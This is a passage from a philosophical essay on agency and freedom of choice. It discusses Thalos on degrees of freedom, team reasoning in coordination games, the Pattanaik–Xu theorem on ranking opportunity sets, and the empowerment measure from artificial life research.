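This reading of the physics is controversial, because one can usually derive the analytical equations from the Newtonian ones by adding the forces that maintain the constraints. Her own earlier paper also limits what follows from it. *Degrees of Freedom* (Thalos 1999) argues that classical mechanics has two formulations that agree on everything one could observe. In one, large-scale facts never differ without some difference in the small-scale facts, a relation philosophers call supervenience, while the other routinely violates it. If both formulations fit every observation, no observed motion can show that a whole has a degree of freedom beyond those of its parts. Systemism may still offer better explanations, since predicting a flock's path from 900 coordinates is unwieldy, but the count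 doesn't favour it over atomism.

What one holds fixed also affects advice about what to do. Thalos, in *Research*, summarises a 2014 paper in which she argues that no decision theory can give a verdict without assumptions about the degrees of freedom. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what it indicates, while causal decision theory judges it by what it brings about. She traces the dispute between the two theories to a disagreement over how to identify the degrees of freedom. Suppose Ann knows only that she and Bob have matched every day for a year. If she goes by what her step indicates, she expects Bob to match her whichever way she turns, so she considers two combinations. If she thinks her step can't affect his and goes only by its effects, she treats Bob's side as fixed independently of hers and considers all four combinations.

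### Is an addiction part of the agent?

Drawing an agent's boundary raises the same problem, and people disagree about it far more than about a thermostat's. In *Agency and Inner Freedom*, Garnett (2017) discusses Jane, a deliberately simplified addict who desperately wants to stay sober but whose urge to drink always overrides that desire.

Suppose that tonight Jane can drink or stay sober, and tomorrow she can work or stay at home, except that she can't work after drinking. If her addiction is one of her own desires, she has three options: stay sober and work, stay sober and stay at home, or drink and stay at home. The addiction then helps to explain why she drinks and stays at home. If it is instead a constraint that rules out staying sober, her opportunity set contains only drinking and staying at home. In Elster's terms, the addiction is then part of the first filter rather than the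 second.

In a 1987 passage quoted by Garnett, Alan Wertheimer claims that constraints are "always conceptually external, even if they operate within the person". On his view, we can call an addiction an internal constraint only because we picture the agent without the addiction. Ordinary talk about Jane fits this idea quite well, since she seems to treat her urge as something to resist or plan around.

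Not every desire can count as a constraint. Garnett borrows an example from John Locke of someone who stays in an unlocked room because he is happily reading. His wish to read doesn't prevent him from leaving. If it did, people would only ever have the option of doing what they most wanted to do. So something must distinguish Jane's urge from the wish to read, and one common suggestion is that the urge isn't truly hers.

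Garnett argues that this suggestion defeats its own purpose. It divides Jane into a shallow agent, who has all of Jane's desires, and a deep agent, who has only those that are truly her own. The urge belongs to the shallow agent, but it constrains her no more than the wish to read constrains a reader. The urge does constrain the deep agent, but it isn't one of her desires. So neither agent has a desire that constrains her. The sentence "Jane's alcoholism prevents her from holding down a job" sounds true only because what "Jane" refers to changes from one agent to the other partway through.

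Garnett argues that treating ownership as a matter of degree doesn't help. Even if the urge is 20% Jane's own, one still has to say how foreign a desire must be to count as a constraint, and any threshold brings back the two agents. Calling the urge a partial constraint doesn't help either. Someone walking through mud is partly constrained from stepping forward only in the sense that some ways of doing so, such as briskly, are impossible, while others, such as laboriously, are possible. When described in enough detail, each act is either available or not. Garnett admits that a better account of partial constraint might exist.

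Garnett sees two possible solutions. One is to keep Wertheimer's principle and accept that freedom from constraints concerns only what is outside the agent. Inner freedom would then have to be something else, such as self-government, but this also depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Garnett compares Jane to a city that can't stop some fishermen from breaking its treaties. The city is failing to govern itself if the fishermen belong to it, but merely lacks power over outsiders if they are foreigners.

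The other solution is to drop the principle and allow that an agent's own desire can be a constraint. This seems more promising for counting options, because other internal facts already count as constraints. Garnett gives the example of a prisoner whose cell has a combination lock within reach. If he doesn't know the combination, that helps to keep him inside, and we can say so without treating his ignorance as separate from him. Moving the boundary is therefore not the only way to change Jane's opportunity set, since her addiction could remove an option even if we count it as part of her.

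That requires another test of which desires remove options. Garnett suggests abnormal strength and unresponsiveness to reasons as possible tests, but defends neither. If the test is unresponsiveness to reasons, it matters whether a large sum of money could keep Jane sober tonight. If it could, staying sober was open to her, as illegal parking is open to someone who would rather avoid the fine. If she would drink no matter what anyone offered or threatened, she doesn't have the option of staying sober, even if the urge is entirely her own.

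## Does a decision problem show how many agents it contains?

A payoff table with a row player and a column player doesn't show that the situation contains two agents, because whoever writes the table has already decided who the players are. One theorist may treat a married couple as a single player, and another may treat them as two.

Thalos uses degrees of freedom to address how many deciders there are. She says that when N people each have a decision to make, and everyone's results depend on all N decisions, the situation ordinarily has N degrees of freedom, one for each decision maker. People who want to coordinate perfectly try to choose as if they were a single entity. If they succeed, they reduce the number from N to one. Thalos calls this social engineering, which takes hard work and can go wrong in many ways.

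### Friends, toddlers and voters

In one of Thalos's examples, two friends lose each other in a crowd. Each could go back to where they met, on to where they were heading, or to some landmark in between. Their choices can combine in nine ways, and the friends find each other in only three. If they coordinate, their two choices become one choice of place. Thalos says that the friends *share* this remaining degree of freedom, because each acts as one half of a single decision-making unit.

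It is not obvious how they manage this. A landmark may be the first place both of them think of, but that alone gives neither a reason to expect the other to go there, since the other is waiting for the same kind of reason. Thalos suggests that a prominent place produces an impulse to go there, and that following the impulse is sensible if nothing counts against it. Each friend can also imagine the other's point of view, which strengthens the impulse because the situation looks the same from there.

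A parent who has lost a toddler ignores the obvious meeting point and searches the places that might attract a small child. The toddler isn't thinking about her point of view. On Thalos's account, this pair also goes from two degrees of freedom to one, but the toddler holds all of it, because she can adapt to him and he can't adapt to her.

Both pairs have a count of one, so here, as in the corridor, we can't tell from the count whether two people share a choice or one follows the other. The toddler is the leader because his parent would search elsewhere if he wandered elsewhere, while he would carry on wherever she went.

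Thalos's third example is an election between two candidates, each backed by a party. She says that strong party loyalty pushes the number of degrees of freedom from N, the number of voters, towards two. Suppose 60 of 100 voters belong to one party and 40 to the other, and each party votes as a bloc. If each bloc could vote for either candidate, there are four possible patterns of votes instead of 2¹⁰⁰. But under majority rule, the larger bloc alone decides the result. The election therefore has two degrees of freedom if we care about how people vote and one if we care only about who wins, although 100 people vote in both cases.

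### Freedom as lack of control

Thalos says that the toddler has all the freedom, even though the parent is much more capable, because she is using "freedom" partly in the physicist's sense, to mean the absence of constraint. In this sense, the ability to follow an instruction or pursue an aim is a constraint. She counts the uncontrolled "dimensions" of action that can swing a social system one way or another. The toddler therefore has a claim to a degree of freedom because he lacks discipline, while the parent's discipline weakens the parent's claim.

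This definition has the strange consequence that the count measures lack of control rather than agency. Suppose the shopper with 12 to spend always works out which of her 19 bundles she likes best, and buys it. Given her budget, the prices and her tastes, her purchase can't vary, so she adds no degree of freedom. Ten shoppers as disciplined as she is would also add none. Her neighbour, who buys whatever catches his eye, does add one, and so would a die rolled to pick the shopping.

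Thalos would accept some of this. She says that an action can serve an aim and still be mine and under my control, and elsewhere she treats control as more than causation. She doesn't have to claim that the number of degrees of freedom equals the number of agents. But then her starting rule only lets us infer N degrees of freedom from N people whose choices are still unsettled, not the reverse.

### Can prudence pick the unit?

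*Units of Decision* (Thalos, 1999) asks the related question of whom prudence advises when it requires an action. A similar question arises in biology, where "the fittest" that natural selection favours might be genes, organisms or groups. Thalos answers that prudence can direct anything to which the notion of utility applies. One person may therefore face two conflicting directives, one as an individual and one as part of a larger unit, and she can follow either without being irrational.

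She argues that prudence concerns only means, not aims. A critic who says that Ann was imprudent to decide as half of a pair must point to aims that Ann's choice failed to serve. If these are Ann's own aims, the critic has already assumed that she should decide as an individual, and if they are the pair's aims, that she should decide as part of the pair. Either way, the criticism presupposes an answer to the question it was supposed to settle.

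The choice of unit makes a large difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Thalos uses the following payoffs.

| | Payoffs to two separate deciders | Total for a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| One defects | 4 to the defector, 0 to the other | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 |

A separate decider does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two such deciders get 1 each. A single unit choosing among the totals picks the largest, 6, which comes from both cooperating. Thalos redraws pure coordination problems in the same way, as a choice among outcomes that each fix a pair of matching actions. Miscoordination is then impossible because there is only one decider.

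But redrawing the table requires new assumptions, namely that the two payoffs can be added together and that the unit controls both actions. If Ann acts as half of a pair and Bob doesn't, she cooperates, he defects and she gets 0. Thalos recognises that explaining how several people come to decide as one body is difficult, and she leaves that problem to metaphysics and the theory of action.

Thalos's argument about criticism seems right, but it concerns which unit is allowed to decide, not which unit does. It is also unclear who chooses the unit. Thalos says that the individual has a choice, but she denies that the decision to collaborate is an individual decision at every stage. If Ann makes this decision alone, individual choice comes first, and if the pair makes it, the pair must already be able to decide. Perhaps some units form without anyone deciding to form them, but a table of payoffs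 wouldn't record that either.

### Buchanan's objection

The economist James Buchanan rejects the idea of a collective decider. "Only individuals choose and act," he writes, and he regards analysis that treats groups as choosers as outside the scientific canon. Thalos replies that her account of degrees of freedom requires only that different people's actions be correlated, not that a group have preferences or a will. Two people could correlate their actions by following the same coin toss.

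This reply protects her claim about degrees of freedom, but it doesn't help with units of decision. Two strangers who act on the same coin toss have correlated actions, but it would be odd to say they jointly decided anything. And prudence can direct a group only if the group has a utility of its own, which Buchanan denies.

Levi (1982), in *Conflict and Social Agency*, defends the stronger claim. He points out that economists already treat families as consumers who make the best choice their budgets allow. We may be able to redescribe everything a family does as choices by its members, but we may also be able to redescribe each member's choices as events in a brain, and that wouldn't make those choices unreal. For Levi, a system is an agent if we can ascribe choices, beliefs and values to it, and if it is appropriate to criticise it by the norms of rational choice. He doesn't think that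 every group meets this condition, or that any group meets it all the time, and he says the same about human beings.

Buchanan also thought it inconsistent to say both that a group has its own preferences and that these depend on its members' preferences. Levi answers that a person can aim at other people's welfare, so an institution can aim at its members' welfare. This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't tell us which groups are agents, and Levi admits that he has no independent criterion for when criticism of this kind is appropriate.

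### The Hi-Lo game

Suppose Ann and Bob each carry a heavy bag in the left hand. If both keep left in the corridor, they pass easily. If both keep right, they still pass, but their bags knock together. We can value the easy pass at 2 for each of them, the awkward pass at 1 and a blocked corridor at 0.

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

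Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game. A *best reply* is an option that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the other player does, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination in which everyone makes a best reply. Left is the best reply to left, and right is the best reply to right, so both matches are equilibria. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each of them randomises and goes left one time in three.)

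It seems obvious that Ann and Bob should both go left, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from best replies. Ann should go left if she thinks the probability that Bob will is above one third, and Bob's choice depends in the same way on what he expects of her. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, consider what happens if Ann starts with a probability of 0.75 that Bob will go left. Left is then worth 1.5 to her and right 0.25, so she should go left. But if this reasoning is sound, and each knows that the other is rational, Bob can anticipate it and will certainly go left, which contradicts the 0.75. The argument rules out Ann's initial belief but doesn't select a side, because being certain that both will go right is just as consistent as being certain that both will go left.

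Caring about each other doesn't help the players in Hi-Lo either. Colman and colleagues weight a player's own payoff at 60% and the other player's at 40%. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1, these weights make cooperation the better option whatever the other player does. Against a defector, for example, cooperating is now worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, while defecting is worth 2. In Hi-Lo the weights change nothing, because both players always get the same payoff. If both pass on the left, the result is still worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to each.

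### Team reasoning

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in such situations sometimes use *team reasoning*, asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team agency and conditional games*, explain Bacharach's version by imagining a director who works out which combination of actions is best for the group and tells each member to do their part. Team reasoners each work out that combination without a director, then do their own part. In Hi-Lo the best combination is left-left, so Ann and Bob both go left.

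In team reasoning, Ann evaluates outcomes by the group's payoff and treats her own action as one part of what the group does. Evaluating outcomes by the group's payoff would achieve nothing here unless she also treated her action this way, because the group and its members rank the outcomes identically.

Bacharach also considers cases where people can't be sure who is reasoning as part of the team. Suppose that Ann and Bob each do so with probability p, and otherwise go right out of habit. If the plan is for team reasoners to go left, both go left with probability p² and both go right with probability (1 − p)². The average payoff to each is then

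2p² + (1 − p)²

The plan for everyone to go right has a payoff of 1. Going left is the better plan only if p is above two thirds. So a team reasoner who expects little team reasoning from others will go right, and we can't infer that someone who goes right is thinking as an individual.

Levi's test seems to give different results for two cases with the same payoff table. If Ann and Bob both go right, neither has made a mistake as an individual, because each has made the best reply to the other, but the pair has done worse than it could have. If they are strangers, it would be harsh to call this irrational. If they planned the walk together, it seems fair to ask why they chose the awkward side, and then the criticism applies to the pair.

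### Coordination without a team

In Robert Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, separate individuals coordinate their actions using a device, such as a coin or a traffic light, that gives each player a recommendation. The arrangement is an equilibrium if each player does best by following their own recommendation when the others follow theirs. If Ann and Bob both go left on heads and right on tails, neither gains by going the other way alone.

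In a more complex case, two people can each yield or push ahead. Both get 6 if both yield, and both get 0 if both push. If only one pushes, that person gets 7 and the other gets 2. A device picks at random, with equal probability, one of the three combinations in which they don't both push, and tells each person only their own part. Someone told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or push, so yielding is worth 4 on average and pushing only 3.5. Someone told to push knows that the other will yield, so pushing gives 7 and yielding only 6. So both obey, never push at the same time, and average 5 each. Their actions are correlated, but each acts only for their own benefit. A correlated equilibrium doesn't solve the puzzle about Hi-Lo, though, because a device that always told both walkers to go right would also give neither a reason to disobey.

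Hofmeyr and Ross think team reasoning is only one way people come to act as a team. Children as young as 14 months join adults' projects without reward, and they probably don't first calculate what is best for the group. Hofmeyr and Ross therefore count behaviour as chosen if incentives can influence it, whether or not anyone deliberates. Even honeybees might meet this standard. Colman and colleagues note that scouts returning from two possible nest sites are in a Hi-Lo game and settle on the better site by dancing.

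Hofmeyr and Ross use Wynn Stirling's theory of *conditional games* to model teams without assuming any particular kind of reasoning. In these games, one player's preferences can depend on another's. For example, if a board member first hears about a takeover bid in the boardroom, his opinion may depend on what the chair seems to want. If he had read about the bid at home, he might have formed a firm opinion before the meeting.

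In Hi-Lo, the method starts by scaling Ann's payoffs to add up to 1, which gives left-left two thirds, right-right one third and the mismatches nothing. Bob's preferences are conditional on hers, and he gives all his weight to whichever match she favours. The method then multiplies his conditional weights by hers, as one multiplies a conditional probability by the probability of the condition. This produces a group score of two thirds for left-left and one third for right-right. Each player's individual scores are also two thirds for left and one third for right. Both matches are still Nash equilibria, but left-left is now what Stirling calls a consensus choice, because it is best for the group and for each member.

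This is a more general account of how a team might form, but it doesn't derive the team from the original table alone. It adds Bob's responsiveness to Ann and assumes that the players take the group score into account. Bob's own ranking of the two sides has no effect on the result, because he would have given it some weight only if Ann had favoured a mismatch, and she never does. Even if Bob would have preferred the right on his own, he ends up with Ann's scores. One could describe this as a team with two members or as one person's preferences governing two people.

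Influence of this kind can also produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of Hofmeyr and Ross's examples, the first player gives twice as much weight to cooperating as to exploiting the other, and the second player does the reverse. Once the second player's preferences have adjusted to the first's, the second player values mutual cooperation at 0.69 and exploitation at 0.18, and so cooperates.

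Brown (2019), in *An intersubjective model of agency for game theory*, argues that separate individuals can reach left-left without any change of preferences. In her model, each player is uncertain what the other will do and forms a view of what the other expects from her. Each player combines the two into probabilities for all four outcomes, then maximises her own expected payoff. The players think in terms of what "each of us" faces, but neither adopts a group's goals. Brown finds that left, the higher-paying option, is the only rational choice in Hi-Lo. Even if one rejects her idea of rational choice, her model shows that two separate maximisers can both go left.

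### Experiments on team reasoning

In practice people find Hi-Lo easy. Colman and colleagues cite a study in which almost 100% of players chose the higher-paying option. This counts against a theory that uses only best replies, but it doesn't show how the players made their choice.

For a stricter test, Colman and colleagues used games with only one Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. Best-reply reasoning leads to the equilibrium, while team reasoning leads to the better outcome. In the first experiment, 81 people, mostly undergraduates, read realistic stories and chose among five options. The second experiment used abstract games with three options. The experimenters paid participants according to one randomly selected game, with an average payment of £9.48 in the first experiment. In games with certain structures, most players in both experiments preferred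 the team-reasoning option.

This is good evidence that people don't always play the equilibrium of the game as written, but weaker evidence that they reason as a team. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 60/40 weights, someone who cares about the other player may give up the original equilibrium for purely individual reasons. People might also expect others to choose as they do, as Ann might after a year of matching Bob, and then pick the option that is best if both choose it, without thinking of the pair as a unit.

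Other experimenters have compared team reasoning with *level-k* reasoning, a limited form of individual reasoning. A level-1 player assumes that the other picks at random and makes the best reply, a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. Suppose two people win money only if they choose the same one of three unlabelled cards. One card pays them 10 and 9, another pays 9 and 10, and the third pays 9 each. Level-1 players each choose the card that pays them 10, so they fail to match. A team reasoner notices that nothing singles out either of the unequal cards. If both players aim for one of those, they will match only half the time and average 4.75 each. The card paying 9 each is therefore the better plan.

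Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, ran experiments on games with this structure. Two of the three equilibria mirror each other, and the third is always best for the team. Level-k theory predicts the third equilibrium in some of the games but not in others. Team reasoning was more common when the third equilibrium gave more equal payoffs than the others, and less common when either of the others, taken separately, was better for the players, as with my cards above.

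 They concluded that no single theory explains coordination.

Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, studied players' reasoning more directly by giving them an incentive to explain their decisions to others in their own group. Team reasoning played an important role when both players received the same payoffs. When the payoffs differed, the explanations fitted level-k reasoning better, and the players often failed to coordinate. So the same kind of person may reason as part of a team in one game and as an individual in another. Written explanations are better evidence of this than choices alone, although people may make their reasoning seem more orderly than it was when they explain it.

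Some evidence also suggests that it matters who the other player is. Attanasi, Hopfensitz and colleagues paired people with members of their own sports team, members of their sports club or students at their university. Smaller and more salient groups made significantly more choices that benefited the group. *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2022) measured identification by how far people include another person in their idea of themselves. Across two studies, identification was related to success in pure coordination games, where all the matches are equally good. This doesn't prove that identification causes team reasoning, since people who feel close may simply find it easier to guess each other's choices. But in both papers the relevant difference was in the players' ties to each other, which a payoff table leaves out.

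### One person as several players

Game theorists can also split a single person into several players. In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten introduced what is now called the *agent form* of a game, which replaces each player with a set of agents, one for each situation in which the player might have to choose. Situations the player can't tell apart count as one. Each agent receives the same payoff as the player it replaces.

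Suppose Carol puts a spare key in the left or right drawer in the morning. By evening she has forgotten which, and has time to open only one drawer. Finding the key in the left drawer is worth 2 to her, because that drawer opens easily. Finding it in the right drawer is worth 1, and not finding it is worth 0. As a single player, Carol compares four plans and chooses left in the morning and left in the evening. In the agent form, morning Carol and evening Carol are separate players, and their payoff table is the same as Ann and Bob's. Choosing right both times is now an equilibrium, since neither agent can do better by changing her choice alone.

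If Carol does remember where she put the key, the agent form has three players: morning Carol, evening Carol after using the left drawer, and evening Carol after using the right. Right-right can still be part of an equilibrium if the evening agent who acts after a left choice plans to open the right drawer anyway. She loses nothing by this plan, because she never has to act on it. Selten ruled out such equilibria by supposing that every agent has a tiny chance of making a mistake. The evening agent after a left choice would then sometimes have to act, and would do better to open the left drawer, so morning Carol would choose left as well.

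The agent form is a way of analysing Carol's decisions, and its players aren't meant to be a count of agents. Carol is still one person when better memory raises the number of players to three. But the forgetful Carol and the two walkers have exactly the same table of options and payoffs, so the table can't show whether it describes two strangers, a couple deciding together or one person at two times of day.

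## Does having more options make something more of an agent?

A table of options and payoffs doesn't show how many agents it describes, but the number of options might show how much of an agent something is. A stone seems to have no options, a cat a few and a person many, so perhaps agency comes in degrees and increases with the opportunity set, the set of options available. Since about 1990, economists and philosophers have developed several ways to compare opportunity sets. Most of them wanted to measure freedom of choice rather than agency, but their results are relevant to both.

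### The Pattanaik–Xu theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start with a finite collection of options and compare the non-empty sets one can form from it. A ≽ B means that set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ~ B that the two offer the same amount. The ranking must be transitive, and each set must rank equal to itself. They then propose three axioms:

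1. *Indifference between no-choice situations*: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. A set with one member offers no choice, so all such sets are equal.
2. *Strict monotonicity*: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
3. *Independence*: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets never changes their order.

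Only one ranking satisfies all three. A ≽ B holds exactly when A has at least as many members as B.

List's apple, banana and coconut (a, b and c) show how the axioms force this result. By the first axiom, {a} ~ {b} ~ {c}. Adding the coconut to {a} and {b} gives {a, c} ~ {b, c}, and adding the apple to {b} and {c} gives {a, b} ~ {a, c}, so all three pairs rank equally. By the second axiom, {a, b} ≻ {b}. Adding the coconut to both sides gives {a, b, c} ≻ {b, c}, so the menu with all three fruits ranks above every pair. The seven possible menus therefore rank by how many fruits they contain.

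The same steps work for larger sets. Swapping one option at a time can turn any set into any other of the same size. Each swap leaves the set's rank unchanged, because {x} ~ {y} and adding the same remaining options to both sides preserves the tie. If A is larger than B, some subset of A is the same size as B and so ranks equally with it, and adding the rest of A's options then ranks A above B.

The theorem only ranks opportunity sets by how much freedom they offer. The shopper's 19 bundles offer more freedom than the single bundle she had when she needed eight units of energy, but not necessarily 19 times as much. The theorem also doesn't cover a shop that sells any fraction of a loaf, because her opportunity set is then infinite.

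Pattanaik and Xu call counting options a "naive principle". According to van Hees's *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (2004), they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, showing that at least one of the three plausible axioms must be rejected.

### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores how good they are. His *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990) responded to Pattanaik and Xu in the same journal issue. In his best-known example, he wants to walk home from the office. One rule lets him hop home on one leg but not walk, and another lets him walk but not hop. Each rule leaves him one option, so the first axiom treats them as equal, but Sen thinks it absurd to say that they give him the same effective freedom. The second axiom is open to the same objection, since someone who can already walk home gains hardly any freedom from permission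 to hop.

Van Hees replies that preferences affect the value of freedom but not how much of it someone has. On his view, the man who must hop is worse off than the man who must walk, but not less free. This distinction seems better for the question of agency. Whether someone likes walking affects how much a permission to walk is worth to him, but not whether he is an agent.

One can also drop the first axiom and let options count unequally. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, gives each option a positive weight and compares the totals. If walking has a weight of 5 and hopping a weight of 1, then {walk} ranks above {hop}, and the second and third axioms still hold. But those two axioms alone don't determine the weights. They require only that a set rank above any smaller set it contains, so they leave open whether {walk} ranks above {hop, crawl}.

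Combining parts of each view can lead to contradiction, as Peter Jones and Robert Sugden showed in 1982. Suppose that every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Three claims then seem plausible: {walk} and {hop} offer equal freedom because neither offers a choice, adding walking to {hop} increases freedom because a reasonable person would want to walk, and adding hopping to {walk} changes nothing because no reasonable person would want to hop. The last two claims imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop} but the same freedom as {walk}, so {walk} must offer more freedom than {hop}, which contradicts the first claim. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a variation on this theorem to argue that freedom of choice has no value in itself.

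Another problem with rankings that use a person's own preferences is that someone can regain lost freedom just by changing what they prefer. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) describes a man who would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but comes to prefer farming after a new government closes the medical schools. If only his favourite options count, the ban reduces his freedom only until his preference changes. Some theorists avoid this by using the preferences a reasonable person would have, although they disagree about which preferences those are. Costella instead keeps the man's actual preferences but uses them to judge what an option adds to his ability to express himself by choosing.

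*Defining Freedom*, an online essay, proposes a different way to include value. If every influence on a decision counts as a constraint, including black socks being a dollar cheaper, then everyone has only one option. The essay therefore measures freedom by how many directions a person can go without a large loss. A tyrant's threat of death almost completely removes a direction, while an extra dollar for white socks hardly matters. On this measure, someone who didn't care what happened would be the freest person. As a reader commented under the essay, a completely flat utility function doesn't determine anyone's decisions. So this kind of freedom is greatest where preferences explain least about what a person does.

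All these proposals rank sets of options using what someone wants, or what a reasonable person in their position would want. They may well measure freedom better than counting options does. But we can't use them to find out whether something is an agent, because we need to know whose preferences matter before we can rank the sets.

### White socks and black socks

Anyone who counts options must decide what qualifies as one. *Defining Freedom* compares the choice of whether to go to a ball with the choice of whether to wear white or black socks there. Each choice has two options, but the first clearly offers more freedom. The essay suggests relying on intuition in such cases.

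A finer description of the options can also reverse a ranking, which is a worse problem than a few mistaken ties. Suppose one guest may go to the ball or stay at home but owns only one pair of socks, while another has to go but may wear any of five colours of socks. If sock colour doesn't matter, the first guest has two options and the second has one. If it does matter, the first still has two, but the second has five. The ranking reverses even though each count describes both guests in the same way. The theorem can't settle which description to use, since it takes the list of options as given.

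Pattanaik and Xu had a similar worry about the third axiom. By the first axiom, a train and a blue car offer equal freedom when each is the only way to travel. The third axiom then implies that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} also offer equal freedom, since both add a red car. But a red car adds much less freedom when the other option is a blue car than when it is a train.

The same two economists later proposed a simple remedy, which is to sort similar options into groups and count the groups. The two cars then count as one group, and the train and the red car count as two. Van Hees objects that this ignores how different the groups are, so a blue train and a red bus would offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

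### Measuring diversity

A more ambitious approach places options in a space and measures how far apart they are. Klemisch-Ahlert considers the range of a set, so a new option increases freedom only if it lies outside the region between the existing ones. If political opinions are placed on a scale from 0 to 10, then by this measure permission to express only 0 and 10 gives as much freedom of speech as permission to express 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. Van Hees finds this odd, but Klemisch-Ahlert accepts it, arguing that free speech is mainly a matter of which extreme opinions are allowed. Van Hees points out that a country that bans only the far right would then have less freedom of speech than one that allows only the two extremes.

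Van Hees tries to preserve the ideas behind Pattanaik and Xu's axioms while taking account of the distance between options. He replaces the independence axiom with a two-part rule. If two sets offer equal freedom and the same option is added to both, the set that was further from that option now offers more. If one set already offers more freedom, it continues to do so as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

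This fails even for a simple choice between holidays of one, two, three or four weeks. The distance from a holiday to a set is the difference in weeks between that holiday and the set's nearest member. The sets {1} and {4} offer equal freedom. A three-week holiday is further from 1 than from 4, so adding it to both sets gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. A two-week holiday is one week from each of these new sets, so adding it gives {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. If we instead add the two-week holiday first, we get {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. So {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} would each have to offer more freedom than the other. Using the furthest member instead of the nearest also leads to a contradiction.

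These results don't rule out every measure of diversity, and van Hees mentions other approaches that avoid the impossibility. Some philosophers also reject the goal. Ian Carter, for example, argues that the diversity of people's options doesn't affect how free they are.

### Counting only the options people take

Gabor and Gabor (1979), in *An Essay on the Mathematical Theory of Freedom*, count an alternative only if at least a certain fraction of a population chooses it. Their measure of "statistical freedom", which they apply to the choice of a profession, has two factors, diversity and independence. They include independence because they call a choice free only so far as it doesn't depend on conditions outside the person's control. If half the boys in a valley become miners and half become farmers, their professions are diverse, but they may have had little freedom if each boy took up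 his father's work.

A simple formula, which is not the Gabors' own, shows how frequencies can replace a count. If the shares of people who choose each option are p₁, p₂ and so on, the effective number of options is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

When a third of the population chooses each of three professions, the result is 3. When 98% choose the first and 1% choose each of the others, it is about 1.04, although all three professions remain open to everyone. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) also develop measures based on frequencies, comparing each person's choice with how many others choose the same thing.

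Such measures give less weight to options that hardly anyone wants, such as hopping home, but they don't solve the problem of the socks. If half the guests stay at home, a quarter go in white socks and a quarter in black, the effective number of options is 2 when we ignore sock colour and about 2.7 when we don't. Popularity is also an imperfect guide to which options a person has, since villagers who all like the same bread can still buy cheese.

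Diversity and independence work even less well for detecting agency, because dice show both without making choices. When a hundred people each roll a die, the six faces come up about equally often, and how a die lands doesn't depend on who made it or where it came from.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), the artificial life researchers Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring how much a system can affect its surroundings by the largest amount of information that its actions could carry to its own later sensor readings. They wanted a general-purpose goal for animals and robots, and reasoned that more influence over what happens next is usually useful.

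They tell options apart only by what the system can sense, so two actions with the same effect on the sensors can count as one. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if we consider only which page is showing, but the results differ if the reader can feel which hand moved. An effect that the system never senses, directly or indirectly, doesn't count, even if someone else can see it. For example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, although the patient has no idea of it.

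Let A be the system's action and S the sensor reading that follows. The uncertainty about S, in bits, is its entropy,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of reading s. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the action. The difference between them is the information that the action carries to the sensor, and empowerment is the largest value this difference can have:

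empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S | A)]

The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. If each action always has the same result, H(S | A) is zero, and H(S) is greatest when all the reachable readings are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the actions can produce. Ashby used the same logarithm for variety.

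Suppose a robot stands in a row of five cells and can move left, stay or move right. Its sensor reports which cell it is in, and it stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. From the middle cell, its three actions lead to three different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At the left end, moving left and staying both leave it in the same cell, so only two readings are possible and its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The robot reaches this maximum only if it moves right half the time. If it chose all three actions equally often, it would move right only a third of the time, and its actions would carry about 0.92 bits.

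One can also measure empowerment over several steps by treating each sequence of actions as one long action and reading the sensor at the end.

| Starting cell | Readings after one step | Empowerment | Readings after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an end | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Next to an end | 3 | 1.58 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| In the middle | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |

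The middle cell has more empowerment than its neighbours only if the robot looks two steps ahead. With four or more steps, the robot can reach any cell from any other, so all five cells have the same empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv apply the same calculation to a two-dimensional maze in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*.

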